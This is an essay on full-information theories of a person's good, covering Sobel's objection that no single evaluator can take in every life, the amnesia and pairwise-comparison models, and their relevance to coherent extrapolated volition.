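# Path dependence and evaluator drift in extrapolating human preferences under full information

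## What does it mean to ask what a fully informed version of a person would want?

A full-information account of well-being holds that a person's good depends on what she would want if she knew all the relevant facts, including what each life open to her would be like. Henry Sidgwick stated one in the nineteenth century, and John Rawls, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton developed their own versions in the twentieth. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI, proposed a similar idea for machines called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), under which an AI would act on what humans would want if they knew more and had reflected further, where those wishes agree. All of these proposals need an evaluator, someone who gives the verdict once she has the information. David Sobel argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) that the approach is unworkable, because he could not see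 how one agent could come to know what every possible life would be like.

### From actual desires to informed ones

A woman wants to drink from a glass that she thinks holds water but actually holds bleach. If what is good for her were simply whatever she desires, drinking the bleach would be good for her, which almost nobody believes.

The obvious repair is to ask what she would desire if she knew what was in the glass. Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, shows how quickly this repair needs further conditions. Facts about the glass are enough for the bleach case, but a choice usually involves alternatives, so she needs facts about those too. She also has to be able to understand what she learns and reason properly from it to her ends. For some choices, ordinary facts may not be enough. Someone deciding between two films can read everything about both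 and still not know how each would affect her, and Shemmer suggests that only a person who had seen them would know. Once all these conditions are added, the evaluator must have lived every life open to the woman with the glass.

On one reading, the woman wanted a drink, not bleach, and information corrects only her beliefs about how to get it, leaving her ends as they were. The philosopher Donald Hubin takes roughly this line, giving authority to a person's actual intrinsic desires. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, defends the more ambitious view that information may change the ends too. He imagines a person who has no desire to taste pineapple but would love it if he did, and another woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart, with whom she would be miserable. In Sobel's view, a desire that rests on a false picture of its object is, in a sense, a desire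 for the thing as falsely imagined, so informed desires have a better claim to be about the thing itself.

One reason to keep basing a person's good on her desires, even though they need so much correction, is that philosophers have had little luck finding a standard of goodness that doesn't depend on anyone's desires. Another is a worry about alienation, which Loeb (1995) raises in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* by asking why a person would take an interest in her own good if it need have no connection with what moves her.

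### From what she wants to what she would advise

If someone wants to see a film tonight, it would be good for her to look up the session times. Her fully informed self already knows the times and so has no desire to look them up. A theory that infers what is good for her from what her informed self wants would wrongly conclude that looking them up is not good for her.

The problem is that informing a person also changes her. In philosophy, the conditional fallacy is the mistake of explaining a fact about a person by what would be true of her under some condition, when that condition would change the fact. Shemmer's version of the problem is less contrived. An uneducated labourer's informed self has learnt mathematics and enjoys proving hard theorems. The informed self's desire for another theorem to work on is very little evidence of what would make the labourer's life go well.

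Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986) contains the standard solution, and *Can Railton Avoid the Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents his formula as designed to solve this problem. The formula concerns what the informed self would want her actual self to want if she were to find herself in the actual self's position, rather than what she wants for herself. This makes the evaluator an ideal advisor, and the film-goer's advisor will tell her to look up the times.

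This answers the film-goer's case, but an advisor also needs some basis for her advice. Shemmer points out that an informed self might want leisure for himself and hard work for his actual counterpart, which would show only that he had a perverse streak. Stipulating that the advisor is benevolent would make the theory circular, because benevolence means wanting someone's good, and a person's good is what the theory was meant to explain.

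### Sidgwick, Rawls, Brandt and Railton

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick begins from Hobbes's view that a man calls good whatever he desires. He replies that this gives only apparent good, since a man may be disappointed when he gets what he desired. The desirable is what a person would desire given "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of having it. For a person's good on the whole, the forecast must also include consequences. Sidgwick denies that a man's choice would be proved good if he foresaw only the consequences of the course he actually takes and never came to regret them. Some kinds of conduct change what a man is inclined to desire, so he may live out "the life of a contented pig" when he might have been something better. The forecast must therefore cover all the courses open to him, and he must judge them now, before any of them has changed him.

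Sidgwick allowed that the full-information reading of the word "good" was "intelligible and admissible", but he preferred to define a person's good as what she would desire if her desires were in harmony with reason. Sobel (1997), reviewing Robert Shaver's paper *Sidgwick's False Friends*, thinks this retreat was unnecessary if weakness of will prompted it. A fully informed agent may know the best path and still choose an easier one, but her preferences remain a good guide even when her choices are not. Later writers took up the full-information formula rather than the one Sidgwick preferred.

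In *A Theory of Justice* (1971, revised 1999), Rawls applies the full-information test to whole plans of life. The best plan for a person is the one she would adopt with full information, and that plan determines her real good. Rawls also states an assumption that Sidgwick had left implicit. For any two plans, the person can say that she prefers one or is indifferent between them, and if she prefers x to y and y to z, she prefers x to z. Rawls presents this as part of the familiar notion of rationality and says that he will not examine it, but it is a large assumption to make about someone who has just learned what every available life is like.

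Brandt's version, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), is closer to a procedure. A desire is rational if it survives what he calls cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly confronts the desire with relevant information, as vividly as possible and at a suitable time. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles. Brandt tells the professor to ask himself whether he would prefer the new post after cognitive psychotherapy. Brandt requires only the available relevant information, which is less than Sidgwick's perfect forecast.

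Railton imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and complete knowledge of his own constitution, circumstances and history. He calls the result A+. His example in *Facts, Values, and Norms* (2003), which reprints *Moral Realism*, is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched and craves a tall glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, and milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus knows this, and also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy clear fluids, but he would still want himself, in Lonnie's place, to want them. Railton roughly summarizes a person's good as "what he would want himself to seek if he knew what he were doing."

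On Railton's account, clear fluids are good for Lonnie because of the state of his body and circumstances, which Railton calls the reduction basis. Lonnie-Plus wants Lonnie to drink them because of those facts, and his wanting it is not what makes them good. Perhaps the theory could therefore do without Lonnie-Plus in the case of dehydration. But Lonnie has countless features, and in less medical cases it is hard to see what picks out the ones that bear on his good, other than the use Lonnie-Plus would make of them.

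### Idealisation and extrapolation

Brandt and Railton arrive at their evaluators differently. Railton uses idealisation, stipulating that A has the knowledge and the powers without saying which facts he learned first. An evaluator defined this way need not have any history. Brandt uses extrapolation, which starts with the actual person and changes her through steps that include repetition and timing. The 
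result need not be ideal. For example, a woman after five more years of reading and travel is an extrapolation of her present self, but she may still be ignorant of a great deal.

At first sight only extrapolation should have to worry about the order of learning, since only extrapolation involves a route. I doubt

 that the difference is so clean. Whoever stipulates an advisor still has to give her some tastes and some memories, and if certain knowledge comes only from living a certain way, then stipulating the knowledge brings a history in with it.

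### Definition and estimate

A theorist may treat what a fully informed person would want as the definition of her good or as a way of finding out what her good is. Sobel (2009) takes the first view, that something is good for a person because she would want it under the right conditions. David Enoch has asked Sobel and others why, on this view, the evaluator should be informed at all. People put fresh batteries in a watch because there is a correct time for it to match. If the time were whatever the watch showed, any reading would be correct. Enoch concludes that those who improve the evaluator must be assuming a good that exists independently of her. Sobel replies that the independent facts are facts about what each option would be like. The evaluator needs an accurate view of those facts, but her preference doesn't have to be based on any further fact about what is good.

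Rawls separates definition from estimate by distinguishing two kinds of rational plan. The objectively rational plan is the one a person would adopt with full information. A subjectively rational plan is the best she can do with what she knows, and she may sensibly stop deliberating once further thought is not likely to be worth the effort. Lonnie, in Railton's example, deliberates even less. He gives in and drinks the milk, feels worse, and then happens on some lukewarm 7-Up because the sign looks familiar. Over several trips, without consulting anybody, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill.

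An objection that refutes a definition by showing that it gets one case wrong may not refute a method of estimation, which can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong. Some sympathisers of CEV rely on this difference, since they treat CEV as a way of learning what people value. They still need to explain what the method estimates.

### Four conditions on the evaluator

A fully informed evaluator's verdict can settle what is good for a person only if such an evaluator is possible. There must be a consistent description of her, but nobody needs to be able to produce her, so Railton can give her unlimited powers of imagination. If having one part of the required knowledge rules out having another, she is impossible.

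The fully informed person's verdict must also be unique. She may be indifferent between two lives, but it would be a problem if two evaluators with equal claims to speak for the same person disagreed. Shemmer, who insists that an account of well-being be determinate, has an example that shows how this could happen. An informed self undergoes a religious conversion that the information permits but does not require, and he now wants his actual self to convert too. Another informed self, who has the same information but did not convert, presumably would not want this.

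The verdict also has to be stable under further reflection. If another month of thought would reverse it, the evaluator had no good reason to stop when she did. Rawls builds a form of stability into his account by holding that a person who carries out a rational plan does not come to wish she had done something else. He adds that a lack of regret does not prove that the plan was rational, because she may never have considered a better one.

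Finally, the verdict needs authority for the actual person. Murphy (1999) compares doubts about full information to the old question of why the decisions of Rawls's imaginary contractors should bind real people. Railton's answer is psychological. If someone became vividly convinced that, on full reflection, she would want herself not to want something, she would presumably feel that this counted against pursuing it, though he grants that logic may not require her to. Elsewhere he says that a person's good must not be "intolerably alienating" to her, which Sobel takes to be a fairly mild demand. Someone who has never wanted butter pecan ice cream need not feel alienated on learning that she would like it. It is much less clear whether the same holds if she learns that she would like a different religion.

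### Path dependence and evaluator drift

Informing a person fully can go wrong in two ways that are easy to confuse. The process is path dependent if two admissible routes to the same information end in different verdicts, and convergent if all admissible routes end in the same verdict. Evaluator drift can occur on a single route, when the process meant to inform the person leaves her judging by different standards from those she started with.

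Path dependence and evaluator drift can each occur without the other. Sobel describes a careful test of which ice cream a person likes best, in which the testers vary the order of the flavours in case a trace of toothpaste spoils the first. If it does, the order changes the verdict even though the taster's standards stay the same. Drift occurs without path dependence when every route changes a person's standards in the same way. If every route led to the outlook of Sidgwick's pig, for example, the routes would fully converge, but this would not improve Sidgwick's opinion of the result.

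Path dependence therefore primarily threatens uniqueness, but it also threatens authority, because a person can fairly ask why she should defer to the self at the end of one path when an equally informed self at the end of another would advise the opposite. Evaluator drift bears on authority directly, and also on stability if the person's standards keep changing. The two will often occur together, since the most likely reason that order matters is that what a person experiences first changes how she judges what comes later.

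Some drift is welcome. Railton describes an undergraduate who thinks he is suited to mathematics, takes courses in both mathematics and philosophy, and comes to prefer a career in philosophy. Philosophy would suit him better, Railton adds, and few people would call the student corrupted. But for Railton, what suits the student is a matter of what his fully informed self would want for him, so distinguishing his case from the pig's already requires an evaluator whose own standards have not been corrupted.

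## Can one mind take in all the lives a person might lead?

Sobel doubts that one agent could come to know what every possible life would be like. He thinks some lives have to be lived before anyone can judge them, and that living one life can leave a person unable to experience another as its owner would.

Sobel credits John Stuart Mill's test of competent judges with helping to inspire informed-desire accounts. Under that test, if someone fully acquainted with two options prefers one for its own sake, moral considerations aside, that option does more for her well-being. Competent judges of tea and coffee are easy to find, but nobody is fully acquainted with two different adult lives of her own, so the theorist has to construct a judge.

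Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, starts from the everyday thought that we could evaluate our options if we had enough information about them all at once. She also cites Allan Gibbard, who defends a nineteenth-century view that the problem of comparing utility between people arises just as much within one person. On this view, a woman deciding whether to become a surgeon or a shepherd would be no better placed than someone judging which of two strangers, a surgeon and a shepherd, has the better life.

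### The argument in steps

Two claims do most of the work in Sobel's argument. A LessWrong post by crazy88 and a co-author, which asks whether the objections to ideal advisors also apply to CEV, gives them roughly as follows. There are lives that a person can evaluate only by experiencing them, and experiencing one life can leave her incapable of experiencing another in an unbiased way. With the surrounding steps filled in, the argument runs:

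1. What a person would want if she were fully informed fixes what is good for her, and full information includes what each life open to her would be like.
2. Some lives have to be lived before anyone can evaluate them.
3. Living one life can leave a person unable to live another as its owner would, and so unable to find out what it is like for its owner.
4. An evaluator who lives several lives either remembers the earlier ones during the later ones or does not.
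5. If she remembers them, she fails to learn what some of the later lives are like.
6. If she does not, she has to get the memories back before she can compare the lives, and the person who then has the memories may be unable to judge the lives they come from.
7. So no evaluator both has the information that the account requires and can use it.

Sobel's argument needs only modest claims about experience. A few lives that outsiders can't grasp, or that spoil a person for some other life, would be enough to refute a definition of a person's good.

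The argument is less secure at the end. It assumes that one evaluator has to take in all the lives, which Sobel himself later reconsidered. The step about restored memories also says only that the evaluator "may" be unable to judge. This doesn't show that such an evaluator is impossible, so much depends on why her judgment would fail.

Sobel also objects that a person has too many idealised selves and that one of them might think her better off dead. Both objections are about whose verdict should count, and neither depends on the claim that experience is necessary.

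### What a report leaves out

The simplest way to inform an evaluator is to give her facts. Suppose a man who has never been religious wants to know whether he would have been better off as a monk. We give him the diary he would have kept in the monastery, his medical records from that life, and a scan of his brain for every minute he would have spent there. If Sobel's claim about experience is correct, he could study all of this and still not know what it is like to get up at three in the morning to pray, believing that someone is listening.

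Sobel can make this argument without taking a side in a well-known dispute in the philosophy of mind. In the thought experiment behind it, Mary, a scientist, knows every physical fact about colour vision but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. Many people conclude that she learns a new fact when she first sees red, and many materialists disagree. Campbell (2006), in *Phenomenal Well-Being*, also wants an evaluator who knows what lives are like for the people living them, but he takes no position on whether such knowledge is a special kind of information. He accepts that it may be ordinary physical information represented in a special way. If a person can get the information into that form only by having the experience, the man with the archive is still missing something.

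The man may not need to know how the monk's life feels from the inside. Perhaps it is enough to learn that the monk has two close friends, is bored most afternoons and becomes very contented in old age. People make sensible choices from reports like this, and a woman can know that she does not want forty years of untreated illness without living through them. But a report has to leave out some features of the monk's life, and whoever compiles it needs some idea of which ones matter to this man. Including everything would not help him either, since he would still have to guess what living that life as a whole would be like.

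A man who longs for the monastery after reading the archive may want the life as he pictures it, like the woman in Sobel's example who was desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart.

Railton gives his evaluator unlimited powers of imagination, so perhaps she could imagine a life in full without having to live it. But the question of what she remembers while she imagines it would still arise. To imagine the monk's night prayers accurately, she has to imagine how they feel to someone with no serious doubts. If her own doubts affect what she imagines, she gets the monk wrong, and if she can shut them out completely, she has done something very close to forgetting who she is for a while.

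### Living the lives one after another

In the serial model, the evaluator lives the possible lives one after another and remembers the earlier ones. But some experiences depend on not having had others.

A first kiss is an easy example. In her first life, the evaluator is fifteen, nervous, and doesn't know what to expect. In her second, she is fifteen again but remembers a forty-year marriage. A kiss may still be very pleasant, but she won't find out what it would have been like for the girl who had never kissed anyone, and by her hundredth life she might hardly notice it.

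Campbell makes the same point with a public event. Suppose every life open to a person includes the year 1963. In the lives where John F. Kennedy is assassinated, the news would have its genuine effect on the evaluator only the first time. After that, she would hear the news while already remembering it, an experience that isn't part of any life on her list.

Her memories also affect what she does, which can keep her from learning about the life she set out to examine. She may remember from an earlier life that a certain man will turn out to be cruel. If she marries him anyway, because the life she is examining includes the marriage, she spends the engagement pretending and doesn't learn how it felt to be happily engaged to him. If she calls off the wedding, she is no longer living the life she meant to examine.

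She knows that her memories have dulled the kiss, but to correct for this she would have to know how much to add back, and for that she would need to know what the kiss was like without the memories. A wine taster who has just eaten an orange can make this kind of allowance because he has drunk wine on other days and knows how it tastes without the orange.

Professional ice-cream testers can prevent a similar problem. Besides varying the order of the flavours, as Sobel describes, they can cleanse the taster's palate between samples and make sure that he is about equally hungry for each. Someone evaluating lives can do nothing comparable unless she can forget the ones she has already sampled. Forgetting would also make each exposure to an option like the first, which would answer Loeb's worry, discussed by Campbell, that repeated exposure may leave a person bored or bitter for reasons unrelated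 to the option.

### Forgetting and then remembering

In the amnesia model, the evaluator lives each life with no memory of the others, then regains all the memories at the end. crazy88 and the co-author report that Sobel treats this as the most plausible way for an ideal advisor to get the experience she needs. They think that anyone who accepts Sobel's two claims about experience has a strong reason to use the model for personal CEV (CEV carried out for one person) too.

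Campbell works out a version in detail, using a process he calls perspective-hopping. A person, B, has an idealised counterpart, B+, who can enter any of the lives B might lead from the present, as often as she likes. While B+ is inside a life, she doesn't know that she is B+ or that she has lived any other. When she comes out, the life is like a vivid dream that she can recall accurately and tell apart from her waking experience.

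B+ then compares the lives in pairs for how satisfying they were. A life gets two points for each comparison it wins and none for each it loses. If she can't confidently separate two lives after going through both repeatedly, each gets one point. Suppose she can't separate life X from life Y, or Y from Z, but is sure that X is more satisfying than Z. Treating near-ties as exact equality would make X equal to Z, contradicting her judgment. With points, X gets three, Y gets two and Z gets one, which ranks them in that order. This repairs the assumption of orderly preferences that Rawls made without examining it, though it works only because Campbell also assumes that every life has a place on a scale of satisfaction.

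The forgetting solves the problem of the first kiss, because B+ enters each life as nervous and ignorant as the person who lives it. The difficulty comes when she wakes up and remembers everything.

Suppose one of the lives was the monk's, and in several others she found religion ridiculous. As the monk, she felt the night prayers were the most important part of the day. Now she remembers the cold chapel, the words and how much it all mattered, but she also remembers decades of being sure that nobody was listening. As crazy88 and the co-author present Sobel's objection, suddenly recollecting a life from one evaluative perspective may be very unlike living it from another. The evaluator's outlook, shaped by memories of all the lives, may be so far from the monk's that she cannot adequately evaluate his life.

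The knowledge B+ brings back also affects the comparison in a more ordinary way. Campbell has her compare two lives that are identical until the last year. In one she is happy and never learns that her husband has been unfaithful, and in the other she finds out. B+ does not know about the infidelity while living the first life, but once she remembers both lives she can hardly fail to know, and she will look back on the happy ending as deluded.

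A defender of full information may reasonably welcome this, because the infidelity is a fact about the first life and the point of informing the evaluator was to let such facts count. The restored memories correct a mistake about the life. The monk's case is harder because the evaluator has not necessarily learned that he was wrong about anything. Living as an unbeliever may have left her unable to care about prayers as he did, but it is not evidence that nobody hears them. Sobel's objection is much more persuasive where the other lives have changed the evaluator's outlook than where they have given her relevant facts.

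It is often hard to tell which has happened. Jackie, another of Campbell's characters, sees a film about a woman whose husband is having an affair with her sister, and judges the woman's life most pitiable. She then goes home and discovers that the same thing is happening to her. Perhaps she now decides that her life is not so pitiable, because it also contains friendships, pleasures and projects that she had undervalued. Campbell asks, without answering, whether her first judgment was impartial or merely cold, and whether her second is more perceptive or a defence against the pain. An evaluator who remembers many lives would face the same questions about each of them, because she experienced it from the inside, as Jackie does her own life, but ranks it from the outside, as Jackie judged the life in the film.

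### Does remembering distort the lives?

Campbell thinks his model can handle restored memories. B+'s character has no effect on her while she is inside a life, because she notices whatever its owner would notice and feels it in the same way. If she went to dinner as you, the dessert or the kind remark that struck you would strike her too. Any distortion must therefore arise afterwards, through memory. Human memory gives too much weight to the peak and end of an experience, but Campbell can give B+ a better memory and let her return to a life whenever she is unsure.

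If the evaluator comes to believe that a life was not satisfying at all, when it was just barely satisfying to the person living it, Campbell counts this as a mistake. On his view, the satisfaction was already in the experience, and her task is to detect it. He therefore expects different evaluators who go through the same lives to agree about them. He even suggests that a lab rat might make a similar comparison between two experiences by pressing levers.

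This is a good answer to Campbell's question of how well a life goes for a person from the inside, but it is much less helpful to Railton. Campbell says he cannot ask what B+ wants for B, because she might not want B to have the most satisfying life. That life might be a serial killer's, and he hopes that most of us would not want it for ourselves even if we knew how much we would enjoy it. On a full-information account, the evaluator's preference settles what is good for B. If she remembers the monk's life accurately and still doesn't want it for B, no satisfaction score would show that she is mistaken.

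Even for satisfaction, comparing lives can add something the owner never had. Campbell cites an experiment by Gary Evans and Dana Johnson in which people worked for three hours in either a quiet simulated office or one with low-level noise. Those in the noisy office showed significantly more physiological and behavioural signs of stress but did not report feeling more stressed. Campbell suggests that an idealised agent might detect such stress by comparing the life with a quieter one. Perhaps she would, but if B+ lives the noisy life exactly as its owner does, she can notice the stress only afterwards, when she compares the two. She would then learn more from the comparison than she could from perfect recall of what the owner noticed.

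Beaulieu (1997), in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, argues that full information changes a person's motives for the better. A later summary of his thesis also credits him with the reply that an evaluator with enough memory can appreciate viewpoints different from her own. This reply has some merit. A grown woman can remember how much a toy train thrilled her on her birthday when she was six. The train does not thrill her now, but she can easily judge that it was a very good birthday.

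She can do this partly because she still values the kind of delight the train gave her. She thinks it is good for children to be delighted, so she can give that delight due weight without feeling it again. The former monk's memory of the night prayers may not work like this. If the evaluator now thinks the prayers were pointless, she can remember that they mattered to him, and even how that felt, but she has to decide how much weight to give something that no longer matters to her. She could take the monk's word for it, but she would then be relying on a report again, though an unusually good one because it describes her own experience.

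### Madness

Sobel's other objection to the amnesia model is that the process might drive the evaluator mad. She has grown up, fallen in love, grieved and perhaps died thousands of times, each time believing it was her only life, and then she remembers it all, which may well leave her unfit to advise anyone.

Railton is already free to stipulate knowledge and unlimited powers of thought, so he could try to meet the objection by stipulating that the evaluator also stays sane. crazy88 and the co-author explain why this might not work. Her verdict can be a standard for the actual person's good only if she is similar enough to that person, and perhaps any evaluator who is similar enough would go mad. If so, requiring sanity leaves the theory with no adequate evaluator.

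How serious this is depends on what would cause the madness. If the evaluator simply has too much to remember, a larger memory might be enough, and it is hard to see why that would have to change what she cares about. The worse possibility is that she goes mad because she takes the lives seriously. She remembers loving hundreds of children, each born in only one of the lives. She could stay calm about this if she were much more detached than the actual person is, but how much a person minds losing her children is surely relevant to what is good for her. Stipulating that the evaluator stays sane might therefore change the attitudes that the theory is meant to consult. Sobel's objection gives some reason to fear this but doesn't show that it must happen, since people sometimes bear terrible losses without becoming mad or indifferent.

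### Sympathy and obtuseness

Rosati argues that the problem goes deeper than memory or sanity. In a review of her paper, Norlin (1995) explains her reasoning, starting, as Sobel does, with ice cream. Someone choosing between licorice and peach can try both. Eating the licorice leaves her tastes the same as they were before, and the same as they would have been if she had chosen peach.

Now suppose she is choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to other people and a life of resolute obtuseness, in which she ignores what they feel. Her choice is whether to cultivate certain sensibilities or suppress them. Normal people must already be a certain sort of person to fully appreciate either life. An obtuse person can tell her friends exactly what is wrong with them and still enjoy the rest of the evening, which a sympathetic person can't do because she notices how they react.

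If an evaluator who remembers both lives is sympathetic when she compares them, she will wince at the dinners in the obtuse life. If she is obtuse, she will think the sympathetic life involved a lot of pointless worry. If she instead takes on the character of whichever life she is recalling, she will appreciate both, but each will seem better while she recalls it, and she will have no settled character from which to prefer either. Norlin calls such an advisor "chameleon-like".

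Campbell finds much the same worry in both Sobel and Rosati, and calls it the problem of a contextless chooser. Being a person means occupying some perspective, and it is doubtful whether someone who fully appreciated every life from the inside would still occupy one or have any basis for choosing. Murphy quotes a related remark of Sobel's, that the limitations idealisation removes "play a fundamental role in shaping our capacity to value" as we do.

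Campbell replies that B+ does have a perspective. She has experienced the lives, much as an ordinary person has experienced a number of meals, and can now compare them as her own experiences. But he concedes that the demand for a context of choice applies more readily to an account like Railton's, in which the evaluator's reactions determine what is valuable, than to his own, in which B+ only has to say which life felt better.

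He also replies to the case of the evaluator who becomes obtuse again each time she wakes. He thinks this could not go on for long, because obtuseness presumably comes from an inability to imagine vividly how other people see things, and experiencing so many other perspectives would wear it down. This seems psychologically plausible. It also means that an obtuse woman who asks what would be good for her will get her answer from someone who is no longer obtuse. Many people would welcome that, but it does not show that the evaluator can appreciate the obtuse life as its owner did.

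Campbell admits that nobody could at the same moment fully appreciate a philanthropist's delight in relieving suffering and a sadist's delight in causing it. But he thinks the two can still be compared, just as people know whether they prefer chocolate or strawberry ice cream without being able to fully taste both at once. He is right that comparison does not generally require simultaneous appreciation. However, a person ranking ice cream flavours has the same tastes as when she ate them. Once the evaluator is awake, she may be unable to share the sadist's delight, and if she can share it, that may have changed her view of the philanthropist.

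### Difficult or impossible?

Norlin is not convinced that Rosati has shown the advisor to be impossible. He thinks her case finally rests on how hard it is to picture such a person without running into puzzles. This criticism is fair, because people often fail to imagine things that are possible, and a theorist who needs only a consistent description of the evaluator doesn't have to make the evaluator easy to picture.

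To show a contradiction, Rosati would need to establish that the evaluator must fully appreciate both lives when she gives her verdict, that the two kinds of appreciation require incompatible characters, and that no one can have both characters at once. The third claim is nearly a truism. The second seems right for normal people, but is less obvious for a mind with unlimited imagination. Campbell and Beaulieu reject the first because they think memory is enough. The example of the monk suggests that memory is sometimes not enough, but it doesn't prove that memory never could be.

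Even if a fully informed evaluator is possible, there may be more than one possible version of her. Campbell quotes Velleman's point that no actual person can know everything, so making her fully informed would require significant changes to her psychology, and many different changes might achieve this. One version might keep her sympathy and have to study obtuseness from a distance, and another might do the reverse. They could then want different lives for the same woman. A theorist could specify one set of changes, but Campbell notes that the choice risks being arbitrary or designed to get the result the theorist wanted. He believes his own evaluators avoid the problem because satisfaction is there for any of them to detect, but he allows that Railton's could disagree.

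### Human limits and the limits of being this person

Some of these obstacles come only from human psychology. People do not live long enough to try many lives, they forget most of what happens to them, and they get bored. None of this shows that a fully informed evaluator is impossible. If Railton can give A unlimited powers of thought and imagination, he can presumably give A more time and a better memory too.

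Other obstacles would face any mind, however intelligent. No one can remember a forty-year marriage and at the same time experience a first kiss as someone without that memory would. The serial model fails for this reason. The amnesia model avoids the contradiction because its evaluator has the memory at some times and lacks it at others.

An evaluator who knew everything would also already know what advice she was about to give. Some philosophers think that a person cannot rationally deliberate about what to do if she already knows what she will do. This problem looks avoidable, because the evaluator only needs to know about the lives the person might lead, and a theorist could leave the evaluator's verdict out of what she knows.

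The harder cases arise because the evaluator must also remain this person. Otherwise, as *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* puts it, she may judge the life by ends completely alien to its owner's. Norlin illustrates the same requirement by comparing goodness with colour. On a standard account, a thing is yellow if it would look yellow to a certain kind of person under certain conditions. On a full-information account, the life must look good to the very person whose good is in question, and being well informed is one of the conditions. A theorist who replaces her with someone more suitable may get a clear answer, but only about what would look good to someone else.

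One mind could perhaps move calmly between the sadist's outlook and the philanthropist's, but it might not be the mind of the woman who asked for advice. The evaluator need not share all her attitudes, since learning anything may change a person's attitudes, and few people think that a woman becomes somebody else by learning about her husband's affair. There seems to be no sharp point at which the changes become too great. But they tend to grow with the range of lives the evaluator has to appreciate, because a wider range includes more lives whose appeal depends on caring about things that she does not care about.

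Loeb argues that no single theory can both keep a person's good connected with her motives and accommodate the idea that information improves those motives. The evaluator who has lived every life illustrates his claim well. She is extremely well informed, but it is an open question whether she still has the motives of the person she is advising.

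## Could the evaluator compare lives a few at a time, or with less information?

Sobel later doubted that the evaluator has to take in so much at once. In 2016 he reprinted his 1994 paper, with a new postscript, in *From Valuing to Value*, a collection of his essays. The book defends subjectivism, the view that things have value because people value them, so the paper is an odd inclusion. Bramble, in his review of the book, calls the paper's argument the most serious objection to subjectivism in thirty years.

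In the postscript, Sobel writes that he is no longer sure subjectivists need to fit so much experience and knowledge "into a single consciousness". Perhaps it is enough to compare possible futures in pairs, without comparing every option with every other. He also considers not comparing lives at all. A theorist could measure how far a person's preferences are satisfied within one life, say 74 percent, and treat that figure as how good the life is for her. Sobel calls such theories isolatable.

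Bramble wants to hear more about comparing in pairs. The original paper already mentioned the idea in a footnote, and he cannot tell why Sobel now finds it more promising. He doubts that it would produce even a tolerably detailed ranking. King (2019), in *David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, mentions the new material but still finds a "bleak prognosis" for anyone hoping to specify conditions under which a person could compare complex options. Sobel wants to judge subjectivism by adding up its advantages and disadvantages, and King asks how much this problem should count. The postscript is easy to overlook, and Asarnow, in *Review of David Sobel, From Valuing to Value*, lists only the introduction and one essay as new.

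### Scoring lives in pairs

Ten years before the postscript, Campbell had worked out how to rank lives by comparing them in pairs. His B+ compares every pair of lives for satisfaction and gives a life two points for each win, one for each tie and none for each loss.

Suppose lives X, Y and Z have satisfaction values of 2.0, 1.2 and 0.4, and B+ can detect a difference only if it is at least 1. X and Y differ by 0.8, as do Y and Z, so she calls both pairs ties. But X and Z differ by 1.6, so she can tell that X is better.

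| Life | Value | Against X | Against Y | Against Z | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 2.0 | – | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Y | 1.2 | 1 | – | 1 | 2 |
| Z | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | – | 1 |

The points give the right order, although B+ detected only one of the three differences. X finishes above Y because of their results against Z. Without Z on the list, X and Y would tie at one point each.

The result holds for other numbers too. If one life is more satisfying than another, it does at least as well against any third life, because it beats everything the other beats and never loses where the other ties. It also can't lose to the other life directly. So it can't finish with fewer points, although the two may finish with equal points if they do equally well against every third life.

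The proof assumes that every life has a value on one scale and that B+ can detect the same size of difference in every pair. Campbell admits that experiences involving very different feelings can be hard to compare, so the second assumption may be false. Suppose B+ can detect a difference of 1 between two lives of the same kind, but needs a difference of 2 between lives of different kinds. A monk's life has a value of 2.0, a surgeon's life at a good hospital 1.8, and a surgeon's life at a bad hospital 0.6. The monk's life ties with both of the others and gets two points. The life at the good hospital ties with the monk's and beats the life at the bad hospital, so it gets three points and finishes first, even though the monk's life is more satisfying. Campbell could reply that B+ may repeat a comparison as often as she likes, which might make her better at the difficult ones.

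The assumption of a common scale matters more. Campbell defends it with the example of someone who thinks that playing catch with her son can't be compared with eating a good Thai meal. He suggests imagining the meal with a hair in the food, then with a huffy waiter and too much spice as well. Eventually she will have no doubt that playing catch was more satisfying. Campbell concludes that the original experiences were too close for her to rank.

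The example shows that a bad enough meal is worse than playing catch, but not whether the good meal was slightly better, slightly worse or exactly equal. If she is still unsure after the hair and the waiter, she may be failing to notice a small difference, or there may be no exact difference for her to notice.

Campbell considers in a footnote the possibility that there is no independent fact about how satisfying the lives are. B+'s own judgments would then have to determine how satisfying they are, but different versions of B+ might disagree, and he knows of no adequate solution. Railton's account is in roughly this position, because it has no scale of goodness that exists before the advisor wants one life more than another.

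### When the winners go round in a circle

Now suppose there is no scale, and an evaluator prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X. Each life wins once and loses once, so each gets two points. If she had no preference among the three lives, each would tie twice and also get two points. The scores are therefore the same whether she is indifferent or has three firm preferences that leave no life best.

This can't happen on Campbell's scale. X would have to be at least 1 above Y, Y at least 1 above Z, and Z at least 1 above X, which would put X at least 3 above itself. If B+ reported such a circle, Campbell could tell her she had made a mistake and ask her to compare the lives again. A theorist who thinks her preferences determine what is good has no earlier ranking to correct her with. He can require her preferences to be consistent, as Rawls did, but consistency alone doesn't determine which of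 the three she should give up.

Sobel's suggestion makes a circle of preferences easier to imagine. Campbell's B+ remembers all the lives when she wakes, so one person makes all the comparisons. If lives are compared in pairs so that no one has to know many of them at once, each pair needs an evaluator who knows only those two lives.

A woman could become a surgeon, a shepherd or a nun. An evaluator who has lived as a surgeon and a shepherd prefers surgery, because she remembers patients who would have died without her. One who has lived as a shepherd and a nun prefers shepherding, because she found the convent stifling after the freedom of the hills. One who has lived as a nun and a surgeon prefers the convent, because she learned there to see her medical career as mostly vanity.

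Each of the three evaluators thoroughly knows the two lives she compared, and none has made an obvious mistake. But their verdicts form a circle. The evaluator who chose surgery over the hills has never lived in a convent, so she never learned to think of surgery as vanity.

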